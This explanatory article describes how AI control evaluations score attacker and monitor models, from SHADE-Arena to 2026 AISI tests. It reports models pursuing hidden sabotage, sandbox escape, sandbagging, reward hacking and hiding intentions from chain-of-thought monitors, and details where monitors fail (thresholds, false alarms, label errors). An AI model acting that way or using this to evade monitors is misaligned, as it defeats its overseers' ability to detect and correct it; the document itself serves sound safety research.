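# Measuring attackers and monitors in AI control evaluations

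## What a control evaluation is and what it counts

An AI control evaluation is a test in which one AI model, the attacker, tries to do something harmful in the course of ordinary work, while a second model, the monitor, tries to notice. The people who run the test, the evaluators, give the attacker its harmful goal. The monitor reads a record of what the attacker did and rates how suspicious it looks. From many such runs, evaluators estimate how often this kind of monitor would catch a model that was really misbehaving, and how often it would raise a false alarm.

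Developers want the estimate because they now let models act as agents that run commands, send email and edit code instead of only answering questions. One job can take an agent dozens of steps, and a large developer runs far more jobs than its staff could read through. Even the records people do read may not be checked well. When Anthropic had a group of people look for sabotage in records of agents' work, they spent more than an hour and a half reading and still did worse than the best AI monitors. Developers therefore use models to monitor other models. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehavior to all outside use in which the model operates tools when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind plans its security on the assumption that a powerful agent could be misaligned (working toward ends its developer does not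 share) and could try to evade oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) compares this to how companies guard against insider threats.

Watching a monitor on real work does not show how good it is. A person can check whether each flag was justified, but the misses are hidden among everything the monitor let pass. miclchen reports in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that OpenAI has acknowledged it "can't confidently quantify false-negative rates" on ordinary traffic without dedicated control evaluations and deliberate attacks on its own systems.

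The cases that matter most hardly ever occur in real work. OpenAI grades flagged behavior from 0 to 4 and reserves level 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from false alarms, only synthetic tests have triggered that level. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise found that most flagged events come from an agent misreading its instructions or being overeager to finish the job, with no hostile intent. A monitor could handle all of these events well and still fail against an agent that was hiding something. Evaluators therefore plant attacks themselves, so they know what the monitor should have found.

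### One run in order

SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces that Anthropic introduced in 2025, illustrates the parts of a run. It contains 17 main tasks, which are ordinary work that a user requests. In one, the model has to read the user's email, work out how much the user owes several friends, and pay each friend from the user's bank account. The evaluators pair each main task with a side task, a hidden goal that stands in for real harm. In this example, the side task is to send $5,000 to a person the user does not know. The mailbox and the bank are both simulated.

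The attacker receives both tasks and works on them using tools such as a search engine, an email client or a command line. It takes about 25 steps on average, according to Anthropic. The test environment records the attacker's messages and actions in a transcript. Sometimes the transcript also includes the attacker's reasoning, which is text that many models write for themselves before they act.

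The monitor reads the transcript after the work is over. It is not given the side task, because then it would have nothing to detect. For the same reason, OpenAI's own tests of this type delete the side-task instruction from the transcript before the monitor sees it. The deletion also makes the test more realistic, since a model with a harmful goal of its own would not have that goal written in its instructions.

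The evaluator chooses how much else the monitor sees. OpenAI runs three versions: a monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only the actions and their results, and one that reads everything. A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

The monitor then gives the transcript a suspicion score. In SHADE-Arena the scale runs to 100, and a transcript is flagged if it scores at or above the threshold of 80. A transcript that scores 75 is not flagged, even if the monitor's comments describe it as suspicious.

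The last check, which doesn't involve the monitor, is whether the attacker did what it set out to do. In the tests that OpenAI built on its own code, software inspects the state of the simulated services afterward to see whether the side task succeeded. *SHADE-Arena* counts an attacker as successful only if it completes the main task, completes the side task and avoids detection. Requiring the main task makes sense because an agent that neglected its assigned work would soon attract attention for that reason alone.

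Other evaluations keep this order but change the setting. OpenAI starts from its employees' partly finished coding sessions, restores the files they were working on and rebuilds the surrounding company services in isolation. The side tasks include switching off monitoring and copying protected model weights, the files that make up a trained model. In one variant, the attacker gets step-by-step guidance for the side task, which tests whether the model can carry out a plan. In the other, it gets only the goal, which is a harder test because the model must also come up with the plan.

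### Four outcomes and three rates

A transcript is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented counts for 200 transcripts that contain an attack and 1,000 from agents that did only the main task.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

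The catch rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of harmful transcripts that it doesn't flag, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. These two rates always add up to 100%, so readers can work out one from the other. The false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

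The catch rate and the false alarm rate come from different rows, so neither is of much use without the other. A monitor that flagged every transcript would have a catch rate of 100%, but it would be worthless because its false alarm rate would also be 100%. Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

In the table, 150 of the monitor's 180 flags were correct, or five in six. This proportion depends on the evaluator's decision to collect one harmful transcript for every five harmless ones. In real use, where attacks are presumably far rarer, a much larger share of the flags would be false.

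For the top row, the evaluator must also decide how to count attacks that fail. Anthropic found that attackers in SHADE-Arena failed in several ways. Some skipped parts of the work or misunderstood the side task, and some claimed to have attempted the side task when they had not. A transcript of that last kind contains a bad intention but no bad act, so it is unclear whether it counts as harmful. Counting failed attacks may inflate the catch rate, since a bungled attack can be easier to spot than a competent one. In one of its tests, OpenAI computed the catch rate only over runs in which the attack succeeded, which avoids the problem but leaves fewer runs to count. The uncaught rate is a separate figure, the share of all attack runs that succeed and also go unflagged.

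### Three questions behind one number

Suppose the attacker in an evaluation completes its side task without a flag from the monitor in 10% of runs. That rate depends on both the attacker and the monitor, so it doesn't describe either one alone. Nor does it mean that one job in ten will go wrong once the model is in use.

An attacker's success rate depends partly on the monitor. In an early experiment from Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), an attacker tried to slip harmful bugs into a codebase past a second model that reviewed its work. The attacker succeeded about 10% of the time when the reviewer was Claude 3 Opus and about 1% of the time when the reviewer was the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

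A low success rate can just as well come from a weak attacker. None of the 14 models in the first round of SHADE-Arena had an overall success rate above 30%, and most stayed below 10%. Anthropic attributed this to the difficulty of the tasks and added that the models were not particularly strong monitors either. Someone who saw only the success rates might have credited the monitor with stopping attacks that had mostly failed on their own.

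Outcomes in deployment depend on things the evaluation does not measure, above all how often a model would attempt an attack. In a control evaluation, the evaluators fix that frequency in advance by instructing the attacker to try.

### Ability and tendency

A test that instructs a model to misbehave measures its ability to misbehave. Measuring its tendency to misbehave, meaning how often it does so without being told to, requires a test without that instruction. Anthropic said explicitly that it built SHADE-Arena to find out whether models can commit complex sabotage, and left the question of whether they are inclined to for other research. According to Anthropic, a model could attempt sabotage because a bad actor trained a hidden trigger into it, hostile text in a document redirected it, or it picked up a harmful goal by accident in training.

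OpenAI has measured both a model's tendency to attack and a monitor's catch rate in a single environment. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking exercises, and planted a second, easier target nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. Without being told to attack the planted target, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did. This left no Astra attacks to test a monitor on, so OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the target. The monitor that read the full transcript caught every successful attack. The tests therefore gave three results, none of which could have been inferred from the others: Astra showed no tendency to attack this target, it had some ability to do so, and this monitor had a catch rate of 100% in this setting.

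Across the system card, ability and tendency moved in opposite directions. Astra, the newer model, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at escaping monitors when OpenAI told it to try, but less likely to break safety and security restrictions when it wasn't told to. Whether Astra is safer depends on how much weight one gives to each result. OpenAI released Astra and described its underlying alignment as the main protection.

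It makes sense to measure ability first, because a model's intentions don't matter if it can't act on them. Following this reasoning, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests Gemini models for skills it considers necessary for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal the developer does not share. It argues that a model without those skills very likely could not scheme successfully when deployed, but this argument no longer applies once models pass the tests.

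Tendency is also hard to measure because it varies with the scenario. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehavior in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system generating the scenarios tried harder to elicit it. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

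A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that also examined Astra, found this suspicion in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Ability tests avoid some of this trouble because the attacker has been told to misbehave and doesn't earn a good score by behaving well. But a model may do worse than it could if the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability. A model that sabotages on request is also only a stand-in for one that has its own reasons, and the two might sabotage differently.

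### Origin and present use

*AI Control*, published in December 2023 by researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, set out the basic method. The researchers told GPT-4 to hide flaws in the code it wrote and measured how often those flaws went undetected. Anthropic's sabotage evaluations followed in October 2024. Besides the game of bugs and reviewers, they included a test in which a model assigned to grade conversations for harm secretly tried to rate all of them harmless, while a second model monitored it for suspicious behavior. The harm ratings fell, but the second model's suspicion ratings rose too. Anthropic wanted such tests in place well before models became dangerous, so that developers would have time to respond. In 2025, SHADE-Arena used longer tasks because models could by then handle them.

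In 2026 this work began to appear in the documents that developers publish about their new models. OpenAI's Astra system card has a long section on monitoring, which covers the three kinds of monitor and several sets of side tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on AI control, monitoring and loss of control. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, lists SHADE-Arena, a measure of ability, among the tests of capabilities for evading safeguards. Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its own reasoning. The company took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor."

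## Scoring the monitor

The evaluator's choice of threshold changes both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose the invented example above used a threshold of 80. The table below adds invented results for the same suspicion scores at three other thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 200) | Harmless flagged (of 1,000) | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 4 | 45% | 0.4% |
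| 80 | 150 | 30 | 75% | 3% |
| 60 | 176 | 110 | 88% | 11% |
| 40 | 190 | 320 | 95% | 32% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. Someone who wanted to advertise it could quote the 95% and leave out the 32%.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each row of the table can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the catch rate up the side. As the threshold moves down from above the highest score to zero, the points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that assigned scores at random would produce a straight diagonal, because at any threshold it would flag the same share of harmful and harmless transcripts. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at the left edge.

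The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes the curve as one number, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for a random one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) formally defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful transcripts score 90 and 70, and three harmless ones score 80, 30 and 10. The harmful transcript scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 70 against 80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

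Evaluators like AUROC because it doesn't require them to pick a threshold and doesn't depend on how many harmful transcripts they collected. But developers have to pick a threshold to use a monitor, and nearly all the practical ones are at the far left of the ROC curve, where false positive rates are low.

The part of the ROC curve with low false alarm rates has little influence on the area under it. A monitor that gives 1% of harmless transcripts a higher score than any harmful one, and otherwise ranks everything perfectly, has an AUROC of 0.99. But if its users can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 0.5%, it catches no harmful transcripts.

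Gao found less extreme versions of this in real monitors that use activations, the numbers inside a model as it runs. One monitor combined activations with the wording of each request to recognize high-stakes requests. It reached an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of high-stakes requests when Gao set the threshold to keep false alarms under 5% with 95% confidence. Part of that gap comes from the cautious threshold. The actual false alarm rate on the test data was only 0.7%, so a looser threshold would have caught more. But an operator who needed that assurance about false alarms would have missed more than a third of high-stakes requests, despite the monitor's high AUROC.

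The monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice at the threshold where it will be used. Gao retrained a monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, this time rewarding it only for performance at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, its catch rate rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false alarm rate fell. The result was exploratory and used data Gao had already looked at, and a similar attempt at 5% made the catch rate much worse.

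Some evaluators now report the left end of the curve separately. *Control OSWorld* (2026), a control evaluation for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, uses a partial AUROC, which covers only the area up to a chosen false alarm rate and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It also gives the catch rate at fixed false alarm rates. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) includes the catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate, because human reviewers can check only a small share of harmless runs. At that rate, the larger version of a monitor called Gleipnir caught 87% of attacks and the smaller version caught 61%. Catch rates like these are easier to act on than an AUROC because they show how many attacks would be caught for a given amount of time spent reviewing harmless runs.

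### When attacks are rare

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be far too high when harmful transcripts are rare. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. A reviewer would find about 111 false alarms for every harmful transcript flagged.

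A better catch rate would hardly help. If the monitor caught all 100 attacks, the reviewers would see 10 more attacks but still have 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because about one flag in 12 would then be real. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be around 0.009%, or about one harmless transcript in 11,000.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for a current model. But a million transcripts is a plausible load for a developer that monitors as broadly as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. That monitoring takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Smaller operations can tolerate a higher false alarm rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that its staff could handle a rate of around 5% when using monitors to check their own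 test runs. At that rate, a million transcripts would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

A monitor that judges every step of a job separately can raise a false alarm at each one. Gao calculates that if 5% of harmless steps trigger an alarm, and the steps are independent, 40% of harmless ten-step jobs will trigger at least one. For twenty steps it is 64%. The jobs in SHADE-Arena ran to about 25 steps, so a monitor's false alarm rate per step would be much lower than its rate per job.

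### Accuracy and F1

Two familiar ways of scoring a classifier are also misleading when attacks are rare. One is accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the monitor judges correctly. In the example of a million transcripts, the monitor's accuracy is about 99.0%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

F1 was designed to avoid that problem. It is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct, so a monitor that never flags anything gets no credit. But precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common misbehavior is. This matters when an evaluator uses one monitor to compare two models. Suppose model A misbehaves in half of its 10,000 runs and model B in 1%, and for both models the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

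| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The monitor performs equally well on both models, but model B misbehaves less often. This difference alone makes model B look much harder to monitor when judged by F1 and easier when judged by accuracy.

### OpenAI's g-mean squared

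OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean squared, which avoids this. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which follows the measure through the training of several models, gives it as a simple product:

g-mean² = catch rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false alarm rate. For both models in the table, g-mean squared is 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.89. A monitor that flags by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

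The measure treats the two rates as equally important, which is a drawback for anyone deciding whether to deploy a monitor. A monitor with a catch rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 10% also scores 0.89. On the million transcripts above, it would catch 9 more attacks than the first monitor and raise about 90,000 more false alarms.

OpenAI instead wanted to track how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, as models change. It calls this monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor, because an agent may omit relevant facts from its reasoning or state them in a way the monitor can't follow. According to the *Safety overview*, Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information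 in its reasoning.

The suite that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has 13 evaluations, of three kinds:

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer.
- **Process evaluations** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
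- **Outcome-property evaluations** use cases where software or some other reliable check can establish what the model did, for instance that it cheated on a coding test. The monitor has to predict that result from the reasoning or the actions.

The outcome-property kind is closest to a control evaluation. The intervention kind is harder to score. A model that picks the hinted answer might have picked it without the hint, so no single run has a known right answer for the monitor.

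*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains how the calculation gets around this. Suppose a model gives answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint pointing to B. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/80, or 75%, of the B answers in the hinted runs, though we can't tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets an adjusted catch rate of 1 if it reports the hint's influence in at least 75% of those answers. If it reports it in 45%, its adjusted catch rate is 45/75, or 0.6. The calculation then multiplies this by the true negative rate, averaged over the runs with and without the hint (a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two rates).

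This works only if the hint has a real effect. With a few dozen runs per question, chance alone will make some useless hints look effective, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to report an influence that never existed. OpenAI had this problem in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Monitorability seemed to fall late in a model's training, which could have meant that the model was learning to conceal what it was doing. When the researchers read the samples, they found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was just getting some questions wrong.

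The revised procedure uses 60% of the runs for each question to decide whether the question qualifies, meaning that the hint had a clear effect, and calculates the score from the other 40%. This split prevents a lucky result from both qualifying a question and inflating its score. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, OpenAI doesn't report a result. Under this rule, the apparent fall in the sandbagging test disappears because too few questions qualify in the later stages of training to give a score.

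Even with the correction, two models may be scored on different sets of questions, because different questions qualify for different models. Noticing that a hint influenced an answer is also very different from noticing sabotage, since a model could be perfectly open about hints and still conceal an attack.

The other two kinds depend on people having written correct answer keys. If a model solves a problem by a valid route that the experts didn't list, a monitor that describes the route accurately will be marked wrong. The suite also includes coding tasks that are supposed to be impossible without cheating. If a model solves one honestly, the solution will still be labeled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly classifies it as honest will lose marks.

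OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognize them as tests, and that each one covers a single aspect of reasoning. It also acknowledges that there is less misbehavior to detect as models become better behaved. Tests that use ordinary reasoning with no misbehavior would still work, but OpenAI says it is an open question how well they predict failures in real use. The suite is better for showing changes from one model to the next than for estimating how many attacks a monitor would miss. OpenAI plans to report its results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models and has added them to the cards of several older ones.

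### How noisy a threshold is

To set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, an evaluator runs the monitor on some harmless transcripts and finds the score that only 5% of them reach. With 120 transcripts, that is the sixth-highest score. The threshold depends on about six transcripts, so a different batch of 120 would have given a different threshold.

Gao uses a standard result to work out how much this matters. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the r-th highest of m harmless scores, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, provided that the scores are independent and ties are negligible. For the sixth-highest of 120 scores, the 95% range is about 2% to 9%. Two evaluators who follow the same procedure with the same monitor could easily get false alarm rates that differ by a factor of two. Their catch rates would differ too, because the catch rate also depends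 on the threshold. A gap of a few points between two monitors may therefore be due entirely to this variation in thresholds.

An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and with only 59 must set the threshold at the highest score among them. If each harmless case has a 5% chance of scoring above some level, the chance that none of 59 does is 0.95 to the power of 59, which is just under 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate below 1% and nearly 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%, roughly what the example of a million transcripts required. Control evaluations rarely have anywhere near 30,000 harmless runs, so their results provide little evidence about the false alarm rates that a large developer would need.

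More runs help only if they resemble the work the monitor will see later. In one test, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for two monitors, aiming for false alarm rates under 10%. On new cases, the rates were 18.7% and 20%. Gao calculated that sampling luck would produce a result like the 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, and concluded that the new cases differed from the original 100.

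Sometimes no threshold gives the false alarm rate an evaluator wants. With 75 harmless runs, the measured rate can only move in steps of 1/75, or 1.3 percentage points, and tied scores make the steps larger. In *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, Chally and Jenish (2026) planned to report the catch rate at a 2% false alarm rate, but their monitor used only seven different scores and gave the top one to 11 of 75 harmless runs. Any threshold that flagged anything therefore flagged at least those 11, so the lowest false alarm rate above zero was 14.7%.

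AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not measure whether a particular threshold is available. When Chally and Jenish tested eight monitors, the lowest available rate ranged from 4% to 98.7%. Much of the problem came from their instructions, which told the monitor what range of scores to use for each degree of suspicion. After they removed those numbers, no monitor's lowest rate was above 5.3%.

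Software that sets thresholds automatically can hide the problem by choosing the nearest available threshold. In early runs, Chally and Jenish aimed for a 2% false alarm rate and got rates between 8% and 100%. In one comparison, two versions of a monitor had false alarm rates of 50% and 25%, a difference that was enough by itself to reverse the result. They recommend printing the actual false alarm rate beside the intended one. Without the actual rate, a reader can't tell whether two catch rates are comparable.

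### When the labels are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the evaluator knows which transcripts are harmful. This assumption is fairly safe in a control evaluation, since the evaluator planted the attacks. It is much less safe for transcripts from ordinary runs, where the model misbehaves without being told to and someone has to find the misbehavior.

METR built the MALT dataset partly so that monitors could be tested against reliable labels. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. The misbehavior in it is mostly sandbagging and reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand and judged 1,014 of them harmless. They presumed the other 8,229 were harmless because nothing had drawn attention to them. Based on the reviewed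 transcripts, METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong.

That would make the measured false alarm rate far too high. Take a monitor that catches 90% of misbehavior and has an actual false alarm rate of 1%. Of the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts, about 494 would contain misbehavior, and the monitor would flag around 444 of them. It would also flag about 77 harmless ones. The evaluator would count all 521 as false alarms and report a rate of 6.3%, although the monitor was right about most of them. If the evaluator then raised the threshold to bring the rate down to 5%, the monitor would miss more attacks because of errors in the labels.

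METR avoided this by scoring monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they caught 87% of reward hacking cases and 78% of sandbagging cases. Here too the AUROCs look better than the catch rates, since the monitors missed about one in five cases of sandbagging. Most of the monitors also gave few scores between 0 and 10, the ends of their scale, which left little choice of threshold.

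METR found its examples of spontaneous reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and then checked each one. Review by hand can't recover misbehavior that all of these methods missed, so it would be absent from the harmful set, and it may well be the kind that monitors also miss. If so, the measured catch rate is too high. For the same reason, METR warns against using the proportion of bad transcripts in MALT to estimate how often models misbehave.

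Some labels also depend on judgment. MALT counts a transcript as harmful if the model attempted the behavior, whether or not it succeeded, and METR says an attempt can be ambiguous. For example, an agent that gives up early may be sandbagging or just stuck.

Most of the harmful transcripts come from models that METR instructed to misbehave. These transcripts have clearer labels, but METR describes the misbehavior in many of them as obvious, and it made little effort to get the models to hide what they were doing. It found no severe sandbagging among the unprompted runs. Even if the labels are correct, the catch rate can make the monitor look better than it is, because it covers only the attacks that the evaluator chose to include.

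## Scoring the attacker

The usual score for an attacker is its uncaught rate. For a run to count toward it, the model has to attempt the side task, the attempt has to succeed, and the monitor has to miss it. The rate is therefore a product of three probabilities:

uncaught rate = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(no flag, given success)

The last factor is a miss rate, calculated only over successful attacks. The three hypothetical attackers below have the same uncaught rate for different reasons.

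| Attacker | Attempts the side task | Succeeds if it attempts | Goes unflagged if it succeeds | Uncaught rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Three attackers can have the same uncaught rate of 10% for different reasons. Attacker A usually fails at the side task, but the monitor misses half of its successes. Attacker B always completes the side task, but the monitor catches 90% of its attacks. Attacker C refuses in 80% of runs. If the next version of A always completed the side task and the monitor still missed half of the attacks, the uncaught rate would rise to 50%. C's rate would also rise to 50% if someone found a way to stop the refusals. B's rate can't rise above 10% unless its attacks become harder to spot. A developer who knows only the uncaught rate can't tell which of these situations applies.

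The third factor also depends on what the monitor can read. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports a similar quantity, "percent uncaught," for different pairs of attacker and monitor, and labels each reasoning model by whether the monitor could see its reasoning.

### SHADE-Arena in 2025

The first scores from *SHADE-Arena* date from June 2025, and the models tested are now far behind the best ones. Of the 14 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 15%. These scores count only runs in which the attacker also completed the main task. The monitor was Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and Anthropic chose the threshold of 80 because it gave this monitor a false alarm rate of about 1% for most attackers.

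Requiring success on the main task lowered these scores a great deal. According to Anthropic, the strongest models completed the side task without being caught almost 60% of the time. Since no model scored above 27% overall, those models must have failed the main task in more than half of the runs where the sabotage succeeded undetected. The 60% figure matters more when the concern is a single theft of data, because the data is stolen even if the model fails the main task. The 27% figure is better for an agent that has to stay deployed to do damage later.

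Requiring the main task adds a fourth factor to the product. Each factor has to be measured on the runs that passed the previous stage, because multiplying separately measured averages can give the wrong score. Suppose an attacker has two tasks. On the first, it always finishes the main task but the monitor always catches it. On the second, it always gets the side task past the monitor but never finishes the main task. It averages 50% on the main task and 50% on evasion, and multiplying these gives 25%, but its actual score is zero. Something like this happened in SHADE-Arena, where some models had non-zero scores on the main task and on evasion but never achieved both in the same run.

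The average also covers tasks of very different difficulty. The strongest models succeeded more than 50% of the time on the easiest task pairs and essentially never on the hardest. Success was still possible on every pair, as Anthropic had at least one example for each of an attack, written by a person or a model, that succeeded without the default monitor flagging it.

The researchers then gave these successful strategies to the attackers as hints. The hints helped on difficult tasks, but they worsened results on tasks where a model already had some success, because the plans were complicated and the models carried them out badly. The attacks also became easier for the monitor to spot on average, although it rarely caught an attacker that executed the plan well. The researchers concluded that these models were probably limited more by their ability to carry out a plan than by their ability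 to think of one. If so, scores on the same tasks should rise as models get better at long tasks in general, even if nobody trains them to be stealthy.

The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.87 against attacks by the two best attackers. Catching 80% of the attacks would have meant a false alarm rate above 20%, which Anthropic considered unworkable in practice. Human readers had an AUROC of only 0.65 on a smaller set of 32 transcripts. Some monitors missed an attack. Others detected it but gave it a low suspicion score, or overreacted to small mistakes in harmless runs.

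### Results from December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now tracks these abilities when it tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. This is closer to what a control evaluation measures than OpenAI's definition, which covers predicting any property of interest. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

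AISI gave models math problems to solve without writing any steps, and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could also plan more of a side task without leaving any plan in the transcript, though solving a math problem is only a rough stand-in for planning.

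AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. In a 2025 test on SHADE-Arena, Anthropic let the monitor read the attackers' reasoning and told the attackers not to mention the side task in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often managed to hide its intentions, but the newer Claude Opus 4 revealed the side task in every example studied, sometimes while noting how important it was not to mention it.

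The finding closest to an attacker's score comes from a test in which models had the side task of escaping a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor read only the model's actions, not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with below 15% for models tested earlier. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the test, code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose.

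The 45% does not show progress from SHADE-Arena's 27%, because the tasks and monitors differ, SHADE-Arena also required the attacker to complete the main task, and AISI left refusals out of its calculation. The rise from below 15% to 45% is much better evidence of change because it comes from one test with one way of counting. The 45% still describes a favorable case for the attacker. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that monitoring's decline will reverse by itself.

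### Which runs to count

Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs and attempted an escape in the other 36%. Of those attempts, 45% succeeded without being flagged, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unflagged escape.

The 45% is a conditional rate, because it counts only the runs in which the model attempted an escape. The 16% is unconditional and measures how often this particular instruction led to an unnoticed escape. The 45% is more useful for judging ability, since an evaluator can't learn from a refusal how good an escape would have been. Neither rate is a forecast for ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to escape.

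Scoring all runs could hide most of the change since the earlier models. An earlier model that scored 14% on its attempts and never refused would have an unconditional rate of 14%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, even though Mythos 5.2 is more than three times as effective on its attempts. Scoring all runs could also change the ranking of the two newest models. DERWENT is behind on attempts, but if it refused in fewer than about half of its runs, it had more unflagged escapes overall.

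The conditional rate still combines two of the three factors, success and evasion. If 45% of attempts both succeeded and went unflagged, then at least 45% of attempts succeeded, and the monitor missed at least 45% of the successful ones. Every attempt could have succeeded, with the monitor catching 55% of them, or only 45% could have succeeded, with the monitor catching none of those. The 45% alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, even though the first would call for a stronger sandbox and the second for a better monitor.

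Excluding refusals also leaves fewer runs, which makes the result noisier. If 36 of 100 runs are attempts and 16 of those are unflagged escapes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unflagged escapes per attempt is roughly 30% to 60%. An evaluator who expects many refusals has to plan for more runs. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, since a model can refuse some tasks more often than others.

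It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. A model might explore the sandbox, conclude that it would be caught, and stop. If an evaluator reclassified 14 of the 64 refusals in the example as failed attempts, there would be 50 attempts instead of 36, and the conditional rate would fall from 45% to 32%, even though every run ended the same way.

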